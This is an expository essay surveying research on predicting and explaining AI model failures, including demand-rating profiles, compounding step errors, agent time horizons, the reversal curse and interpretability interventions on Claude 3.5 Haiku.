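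Some disagreements about whether a model can reason probably arise because tests demand different levels of reasoning. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 4 will look like a good reasoner on a test that demands level 2 and a poor one on a test that demands level 5. The demand ratings also show that many benchmarks measure more than their names suggest. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also places considerable demands on almost every other scale. A model that fails these questions may be able to reason but lack another ability they require.

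Other disagreements are about how models reach their answers, and a success rate can't settle those. Beger and colleagues, for example, accept o3's high score on ConceptARC but object to the rules it used. A model's level for logical reasoning also can't explain why GPT-4 could decode McCoy and colleagues' cipher with a shift of three but not with a shift of two. The atypicality scale might predict the difference, but a sceptic would take that as support for their view, because a general decoding method should work equally well for both shifts.

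### Whether "ability too low" is an explanation

By definition, a model with an ability of 2 fails half of the questions at level 2. Saying that it failed a level 4 question because its ability was too low can therefore sound like saying that a student failed a French exam because they are bad at French.

Even that remark about the student is informative, because it rules out illness and bad handwriting and predicts trouble in the next French exam. ADeLe's explanations are informative for the same reason. GPT-4o rates a question's demands without knowing which models answered it correctly, and ADeLe estimates a model's ability from its results on other questions, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Each explanation also identifies one of 18 demands as the problem, which gives a developer more information than a low score would.

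It's difficult to identify which demand caused a failure, though, because demands often rise together. In this battery, questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logical reasoning too. If a model fails a question where both demands exceed its abilities, we can't tell which one was responsible. Zhou and colleagues also found that a predictor with only six of the scales was about as accurate as one with all 18. The full predictor's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models have 18 separate abilities.

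Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal. To support that claim, researchers would need to change one demand of a question, keep the others the same and check whether the result changes as predicted. The accuracy figures can't replace such a test, because they come from existing questions that differ in many ways at once. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, describes the method as "linking" performance to a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which fits the evidence better.

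The scales may also miss causes of failure that don't apply to people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same ratings, defines a question's demands as what a fully competent solver needs to answer it. Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" requires very little of such a solver, so the simple rule would predict success for almost any chatbot. None of the 18 scales accounts for how tokens make this task harder for chatbots. The method is therefore likely to be worst at predicting the failures that most surprise people.

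### Profiles that compare models with people

The jaggedness profiles that Morris and colleagues propose resemble ability profiles, but they compare a model with the human average. They therefore show where users would be misled if they expected the model to perform like a person. They can't be used to predict whether the model will get a particular new question right, because the method has no ratings for the question.

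Morris and colleagues consider three sets of categories for these profiles: cognitive abilities, practical skills such as writing or coding, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. One advantage of cognitive abilities is that there are only about ten to twenty. But Morris and colleagues warn that such categories may lead researchers to overlook AI skills that people don't have, and that a system with a high score on a cognitive test may not be good at useful work. Both warnings also apply to ADeLe. Practical skills mean more to someone choosing a product, but one European list of them has about 14,000 entries.

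They also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users experience. A large difference could mean that people don't know how to prompt the model, or that the tests don't resemble real work. So far this is only a proposal.

### How small errors add up

Zhou and colleagues include volume among their scales because a task can be hard even when each of its parts is easy. For example, more people and models will fail a question that requires ten easy additions to all be right than a question with only one of those additions.

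Simple probability shows how fast this effect grows. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the earlier steps. As with repeated attempts at one question, its chance of getting all *T* steps right is

*p*^*T*

A model that gets 99.99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% right has a 0.0045% chance, or about one in 22,000. A test of 100 single steps would hardly distinguish the two, because the first model would get full marks 99% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

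The same formula gives the longest task that a model will complete at least half the time. Setting *p*^*T* equal to 0.5 gives *T* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model handle tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress can therefore look slow on short tests even while models are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks.

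### Testing whether accuracy stays the same

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step and that it never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

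Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Its accuracy must therefore have been below 99% on later turns, and the results for individual turns confirmed that accuracy fell as the task went on.

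A model's accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the length itself or because of the model's own earlier mistakes, since a model trained to continue text may follow a series of wrong answers with another. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100, when the conversation was equally long in every version. The more errors they put in, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record contained no errors, but they too got worse as errors were added.

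Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after 100 wrong answers as after 100 right ones. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the view that the record of past mistakes was lowering their accuracy.

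The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. These rates are rough, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that many failures on long tasks, including those in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, are failures to carry out a plan rather than failures to reason. Their experiment shows that models can fail to carry out a plan even when their reasoning isn't at fault, but it doesn't rule out poor reasoning in other cases. A constant error rate for every kind of step can't explain why models in *The Illusion of Thinking* went wrong much sooner in River Crossing than in the Tower of Hanoi.

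### A half-life for AI agents

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure its length by how long it takes people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert would take for each task, gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In early 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

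Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. In statistics, a hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that hasn't failed yet. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task that takes people *t* minutes,

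success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how short a task must be for an agent to be reliable. The horizon for a success rate of *q* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *q* / ln 0.5. This multiplier is 0.32 for a success rate of 80%, about 1/7 for 90%, and about 1/70 for 99%. An agent with a 59-minute half-life would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people 51 seconds or less. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had measured 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

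We would expect a constant hazard if a task consists of many small parts and an agent that fails any part fails the whole. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to recover better, succeeding at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which gives only 0.4%. The difference between people and the constant-hazard model is therefore even larger than he thought.

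### Later curves and what they can show

Ord changed his mind within a year. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much *k* matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

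| Value of *k* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 22% |

A lower *k* makes long tasks look more achievable and short ones less reliable. The 99% horizons for the lower values are implausibly short, which suggests that the formula doesn't work that far from the 50% point. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this formula and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizon, although a lot of useful work needs that level of reliability.

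Forecasts of future progress are just as uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to the data. The models fitted past progress equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the hazard falls during a task. Ord had mentioned the difficulty in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one. If half the tasks are hard, it will complete 63% of ten-minute tasks. With a single constant hazard for all tasks, that rate would imply 15% success on 40-minute tasks, but the agent will complete 34%, because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every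 task.

Running each task twice can help distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard is constant within a task, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half hour is riskier than the first, so an agent will complete both 30-minute runs more often than one 60-minute run. If the hazard falls, the agent will complete the 60-minute run more often.

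Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the first set of METR data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the second set, they did so for three of the five models that could be tested the same way. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the effect was too uncertain to establish for any of the ten strongest models.

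Even the clearer results assume that a 30-minute task is like the first half of a 60-minute one, which researchers can't test with METR's data. If hour-long tasks are more than twice as hard for agents as half-hour ones, the hazard will seem to rise even if agents don't get worse as they work. To test the assumption, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

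### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. On the simple formula, a language model should have no chance of completing that many steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training.

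MAKER requests one move at a time, each time from a fresh copy of the model. The copy is given the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. For every move, MAKER collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards replies that are very long or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that these were often signs of confusion.

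If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The task succeeds if the right answer wins every vote, so the chance of success is the chance that the right answer wins a single vote, raised to the power of the number of moves. The table gives the results for 1,048,575 moves.

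| Chance that one reply is right | No voting | Lead of two votes | Lead of three | Lead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Each extra vote cuts the chance of a wrong decision by a factor of about 100 or 1,000. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the model's error rate from a sample of moves and used the formula to calculate that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. The successful run is therefore a real test of their theory, but it is only one test.

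MAKER is consistent with the rule that errors add up, but it drops the assumption that a model never corrects its mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini still made mistakes roughly one time in a thousand, but the other replies outvoted them before they could affect the next move. The error rate hardly changed as the researchers added discs, partly because each request started afresh, so no copy of the model saw a long record or a series of earlier errors.

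Splitting the task isn't enough without a way to catch errors. A system that makes one mistake per thousand moves and doesn't use voting would complete a ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and a 20-disc puzzle almost never. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept failing when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle without adding a vote.

Voting works only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven runs out of ten. If that is its true success rate and the runs are independent, repeating the question until one answer leads by three votes would raise the rate to 93%. For a model that is right only three times in ten, the same procedure would lower the rate to 7%. The 33 models that never answered "drive" would almost certainly settle on "walk", regardless of the number of votes.

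The same danger exists within a long task if a few steps are much harder than the rest. In the Tower of Hanoi run, the first two replies were both wrong more often than if errors had been independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away long and badly formatted replies reduced shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and chose a puzzle that divides neatly into single moves. In most jobs, someone first has to work out the steps, and voting on each step can't correct a bad plan.

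## Finding the cause of a failure and testing it by intervention

Demand ratings and step counts help predict how often a model will fail, but they don't show what made it fail. To find a cause, researchers change whatever they suspect in the model, its training or the task, and check whether the failure goes away. They have used these changes, called interventions, to test several rival explanations of one failure, the reversal curse.

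### From an anecdote to an experiment

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This example alone proves little, because OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 not to identify private people.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, suspected a more general cause, that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". To test this, they had GPT-4 invent facts that no model had been trained on, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts worded with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Then they asked the model about every fact in both directions.

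| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. A model could also score zero despite having partly learned the facts, so for the facts that put the name first, Berglund and colleagues checked the probability GPT-3 assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than for a random name. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-7b also failed to reverse the facts, and a larger training set didn't help.

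The researchers then tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name the parents of popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do better when the answer is likely text would suggest that naming the child should be easier, since "Tom Cruise" is far more common than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Privacy training is also a poor explanation, because Llama models with no assistant training showed the same gap. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 saw in which order, so the tests with invented facts are better evidence.

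### Where the curse doesn't apply

GPT-3 could reverse invented facts almost perfectly when the prompt contained them. After three worked examples, every version scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. The reversal curse therefore affects the recall of facts from training, not the ability to infer "B is A" from "A is B". GPT-4's difficulty sorting words into reverse alphabetical order sounds similar but must have another cause, because the words were in the prompt.

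A model can also learn both directions if its training text contains both. Well-known facts usually appear in both orders, which makes the curse hard to notice in everyday use. Berglund and colleagues had included another 30 invented facts in both orders, hoping that GPT-3 would learn the pattern and apply it to the other facts, but it didn't. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect this extreme.

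Written reasoning helps models reverse facts only somewhat. When asked to name a woman's famous child, a reasoning model could in principle go through famous actors and recall each one's mother, because it learned the facts in that direction. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that training a model to reason produced some correct reversals on Berglund and colleagues' data, while ordinary fine-tuning produced none even after many attempts. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

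### The direction of training

The simplest explanation is that a language model is trained only to predict what comes next. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" adjusts the parameters so that the model produces the film when given the name. The same adjustment does not have to make it produce the name when given the film. Berglund and colleagues sketched this explanation without testing it, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the training objective.

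If the explanation is right, training in the other direction should fix the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once backwards with chosen phrases, such as names, kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. The result fits the explanation but is a weak test of it, because almost any theory predicts that a model will improve at a task it was trained on. In *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) object that the method doubles the training text to fix a single problem.

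In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) ran a more precise test. They trained two models to restore hidden words, so the models sometimes had to recover a name from the rest of the sentence. The first model, BERT, reads text in both directions. The second, Google's Gemma 3, reads left to right, so they placed a copy of each sentence with gaps before the complete sentence. They then repeated the training but never hid the name that answers the reversed question.

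| Test facts | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with gapped copy | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts (small models trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models were still trained to fill gaps, and BERT still processed text in both directions. The only thing missing was training to produce the name from the rest of the fact, and without it the models never reversed a fact. This supports the explanation much more strongly than Golovneva and colleagues' result does, because the experiment removes one factor and leaves the others in place. It also corrects the explanation slightly, since processing text in both directions isn't enough if the model is never trained to produce the name.

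### Names and the things they stand for

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, look for the cause of the reversal curse in how a model represents people and things. Someone who reads "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and later "Mary Stone's husband" connects both mentions to one woman. They suspect that language models don't do this reliably, because a network recognises names in its early layers and produces them in its late layers, and so may have unconnected representations of Mary Stone in a question and Mary Stone as an answer. Names also overlap, so training that should change only what the model stores about Mary Stone may also change what it stores about Mary Smith.

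To test this, they trained small models on artificial facts. The models saw facts about one large group of entities in both directions and facts about another group in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. When each entity had its own symbol, the models ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means the right answer always comes first). When each entity had a two-part name whose parts also appeared in other names, the models scored 0.0%.

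This counts against the simplest version of the direction explanation, that predicting from left to right makes reversal impossible. The models never saw the missing direction of the tested facts, yet with separate symbols they could work it out from the pattern in other facts.

Wang and Sun then intervened on the two causes they suspected. Much of the ability returned when they changed the model to predict its own internal representation of an entity rather than the words of its name. This changed model did worse when more entities shared each part of a name, and better with a memory layer that kept the names separate. The memory layer didn't help an ordinary model that predicted names word by word, so the unconnected representations were the main obstacle in these experiments. They acknowledge that their remedy works only because they knew where in the network to find each entity, which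 researchers can't assume for ordinary text.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the models that had learned to reverse facts stored each fact once, in a form that works in both directions. If so, the internal state for the forward question should resemble the state for the reverse question. The two states were far apart, and in the left-to-right model a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The models seemed to store the two directions separately, although the test doesn't rule out a more complicated link between them. A model can therefore pass a reversal test without the kind of unified knowledge that Wang and Sun consider missing.

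### A proof about a very small model

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model simple enough for a mathematical proof. The model has one layer, treats each name as a single token, and stores its knowledge in a grid of weights. Each column stands for a name in the question and each row for a possible answer. A larger weight makes that answer more likely when the question contains that name.

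Suppose every training fact has the form "Alice's husband is Bob". Sorting the names into wives and husbands divides the grid into four blocks.

| | Question names a wife | Question names a husband |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a wife | Upper left: links each wife to herself | Upper right: links each husband to his wife |
| Answer is a husband | Lower left: links each wife to her husband | Lower right: links each husband to himself |

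Training on these facts fills the lower-left block. Ma and colleagues prove that the upper-right block stays flat, so Bob's column has the same value for every wife. When asked for Bob's wife, the model therefore scores Alice the same as any other wife. Berglund and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-3, which gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

The block stays flat because this kind of training tends towards the smallest weights that answer every training question correctly by a fixed margin. A two-by-two version of the grid, with one number for the strength of the links in each block, shows how this works. If *p* and *q* are in the top row and *r* and *s* in the bottom row, the relevant measure of size is

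√(*p*² + *q*² + *r*² + *s*² + 2|*ps* − *qr*|)

The forward facts require only that *r* be at least 1. With *r* at 1 and the other numbers at 0, the size is 1. Raising *q*, the reverse link, to 1 would increase the size to 2 without improving any answer that training checks, so *q* stays at 0.

Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force *p* and *s* up to 1 as well. The size is now √5, or about 2.24, if *q* stays at 0, but it falls to 2 if *q* rises to 1, because the two rows become identical. The smallest solution therefore includes the reverse link, even though no training example requires it. Bob's column now favours both Alice and Bob, and the word "wife" or "name" in the question selects between them.

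The proof supports the direction explanation for a model trained only on forward facts, but it also shows that the right extra data can remove the failure without any reversed facts. The proof depends on strong assumptions. The researchers fix how much attention the model pays to each word and represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" from the start, whereas a real model would have to learn both.

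### Trying the bridge on a real model

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on 100 couples with randomly paired names. The model never answered a reversed question correctly with forward facts alone, but it answered about 50% correctly with a version of the bridge.

The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, however. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, together with six copies of each forward fact. The two versions are equivalent in the simplified model, but the second trains the real model to produce Alice's name from a description of her husband. That is close to the practice Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary, so the bridge contains somewhat more reverse information than it appears to.

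The model reversed fewer facts as the names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50% with ordinary two-token names and 10% with three-token names. The proof covers only single-token names, which is also where the remedy worked best. Wang and Sun's explanation accounts better for the drop with longer names, since a model has to assemble a longer name from parts before it can attach a fact to it.

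The researchers also varied weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. If small weights favour the reverse link, stronger weight decay should raise accuracy. Accuracy rose from 12% at a setting of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, which supports the proposed mechanism. It then fell to 33% at 0.45, perhaps because decay that strong also interferes with learning the facts.

### Models that fill in words in any order

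Masked diffusion models, which are language models that write by filling in hidden words in any order, suffer much less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that training sometimes hides the name at the start of a sentence and has the model predict it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this explanation is incomplete. When "Daphne Barrington" is hidden at the start of the sentence, the model learns to recover it from a film title on its right, but the reversed question puts the title on the left.

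Jeon and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model, the link from title to name doesn't depend on the title's position. Position affects only how strongly the model attends to the title. Training on one arrangement therefore strengthens a link that the model can also use in the other. They found patterns consistent with this account in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, but their result about attention relies on statistical assumptions that they don't claim hold in real models.

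This shared link is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' separate entries because it runs only from title to name. The link from name to title is a different entry, just as the upper-right and lower-left blocks are different parts of Ma and colleagues' grid. The experiments favour a revised form of the direction explanation, in which a model can reverse a fact if its training either required the reverse link or made that link the most efficient way to store something else. Wang and Sun's work helps to explain why a model with many examples of reversal still can't apply the pattern to new names.

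### A misfiring signal inside Claude

Researchers can also intervene inside a trained network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, sometimes invents facts. They looked for features, patterns of activity that people can connect with a concept. They built a more readable approximation of the network to trace how features affect each other, then tested what they found by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

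When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a sportsman. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply, and they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball" because features for known people and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" features.

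| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | Haiku names a sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Haiku sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Haiku still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Haiku invents an answer |
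| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" | Haiku refuses to answer |

The Karpathy question is the most useful because Haiku got it wrong without any intervention by the researchers. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal even though Haiku had no paper to name. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, is less well known. His name didn't activate these features, and Haiku answered that it couldn't name a paper.

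The statistical theory of hallucination explains why a base model guesses, while this account explains why a chatbot that often admits ignorance guessed about one researcher and not the other. The account implies that chatbots should invent answers most often about people whose names appear often in the training text but about whom the text contains little of what the user wants to know. Tracing a few questions isn't enough to establish that pattern.

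Activating the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku less willing to answer about Jordan, but the result in the table doesn't match that prediction. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features much more strongly than they vary in normal use, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human work. The experiments are good evidence about why Haiku invented Karpathy's paper, but other hallucinations, in Haiku or in other models, may have different causes.

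### Supplying or corrupting one step of a task

Researchers who can't look inside a model can still intervene on the task. Giving LLaVA-1.5 better image descriptions, which raised its score on ACRE, was an intervention on one step, perception. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) develop a general method for models that work with pictures and video. They divide a task into steps and map how the steps depend on each other. For each step, they then give the model the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer or nothing.

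The researchers applied the method to 12 leading models using CADET, a set of ten tasks divided into 46 steps. In one task, which involves putting several views in order, a model might fail because it is bad at reasoning about time or because it misjudged where the camera was. Accuracy on this task rose from 27% to 65% when the researchers supplied the answer to one step. That answer fixed (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 52%, of the failures. A different step had the lowest score when tested separately, so a developer who started with the lowest-scoring step would have chosen the wrong one.

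Giving the models correct answers to all the earlier steps raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 41% to 72%. This removed more than half of the apparent reasoning failures without changing the models' reasoning. On tasks about space and time, 72% to 75% of the errors remained, which points to a weakness in the final step. Across the tasks, supplying the correct answer to only the most important step gave 84% of the improvement from supplying correct answers to all of them.

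Wrong intermediate answers lowered every model's accuracy on perception and spatial tasks but, unexpectedly, raised it on reasoning tasks for 10 of the 12 models. Even a wrong answer may show a model how to divide up the problem. Some of the rise from 41% to 72% may therefore come from seeing the steps rather than from having the right answers to them. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones, as some of Hu and colleagues' measures do, helps to separate the two effects.

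The method can find only the steps its designers have listed, and a model may solve the task by another route. If a model has difficulty reading small print in a picture, but that step isn't on the list, the method will attribute the resulting errors to whichever listed step depends on it.

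## What a good theory of AI failure must do

Researchers have tested few explanations of AI failures as thoroughly as those of the reversal curse. Feldstein (2026), in *Literally Nobody Understands AI. That’s bad*, complains that popular explanations, such as models' lack of a body or of a "world model", predict nothing, so they can't be proven wrong. He adds that no widely accepted theory makes predictions that could turn out false. Some theories do make such predictions. For example, McCoy and colleagues predicted that GPT-4 would decode unlikely sentences worse than likely ones, a prediction that could have failed. But researchers haven't agreed on what a good theory has to do. The problems with existing theories suggest seven requirements, several of which philosophers of science discussed long before language models existed.

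### Predicting cases nobody has tried

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and prior conditions, so anyone who had known both in advance could have predicted it. Li and colleagues' account of the car wash question has this form because it implies that a model that recommends walking at 50 metres should recommend driving at some longer distance. "Language models lack common sense" fits the same wrong answer, but it can't be used to predict which errands a model will get wrong.

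A good theory's predictions have to cover new cases, because a theorist can find something in common among almost any set of known failures. They also have to beat a simple guess. If a model fails 90% of the tasks in a set, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time.

The choice of simple guess also matters. Saban tried predicting a missing model's failures by combining the results of the five most similar models. This beat a majority vote of all the other models but did worse than copying the single most similar one, with an 84% rather than 88% chance of ranking a failed group of questions above another group.

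*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) shows how much a program's measured accuracy at predicting failures can depend on whether it is tested on new cases. The program uses the internal state of a model controlling a robot to predict what kind of failure is coming. On a real robot, its accuracy was 171% higher than always guessing the most common kind when the tasks were ones it had seen before, but only 8% higher when they were new. In simulation the drop was smaller, from up to 149% to up to 79%.

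A correct theory can still predict badly when people can't measure the conditions it depends on. Geologists know why earthquakes happen and can predict where they will be common, but they can't predict the date of the next one. A theory of AI failure should at least predict where failures will be common.

### Explaining successes and failures together

A good theory of AI failure must also explain when the system succeeds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. McCoy and colleagues' theory explains both results, since 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text. The claim that GPT-4 can't count might explain its errors with 29, but not its success with 30.

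A factor present in every answer can't explain why some answers are wrong. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) traces language models' programming mistakes to their "stochastic" architecture, which produces statistically likely text, and human programmers' mistakes to the way people think. But a model uses the same architecture when it writes a program that works. The paper gives a more informative example: if someone replaced every C++ output command in the training text with Python's, the model would keep making that mistake in C++. Because only the output commands were altered, the training text explains why the model gets those commands wrong and others right.

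Explaining why a system fails also requires some theory of how it succeeds, even if that theory goes unstated. A mechanic can blame a breakdown on a burst tyre without describing how cars work, but that explains the breakdown only because a car needs sound tyres to run. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "known answer" features that let the model answer correctly about Michael Jordan also help to explain why it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

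### Conditions that people can check beforehand

Many researchers believe that models fail on tasks outside their training distribution, meaning the kinds of material in their training data and how often each appears. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies this idea to the reasoning that models write out, arguing that this reasoning works on questions like those in training and fails as the task, length or format becomes less familiar.

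The theory that models fail on tasks outside their training distribution is often untestable, because a defender can explain either result. If a model solves a new puzzle, the defender can say that the training text must have contained something similar, and if it fails, that the puzzle was outside the distribution. Before July 2026, finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have looked clearly outside the distribution, because nobody had published one. Now that Levent Alpöge and Claude have found one, a defender can say that the training text contained plenty of algebra.

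The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the same manoeuvre in the history of mathematics. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Some mathematicians rescued the formula by deciding that the hollow cube wasn't a real polyhedron, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". If people can redefine "polyhedron" each time a counterexample appears, they can't use the formula to predict anything about the next solid.

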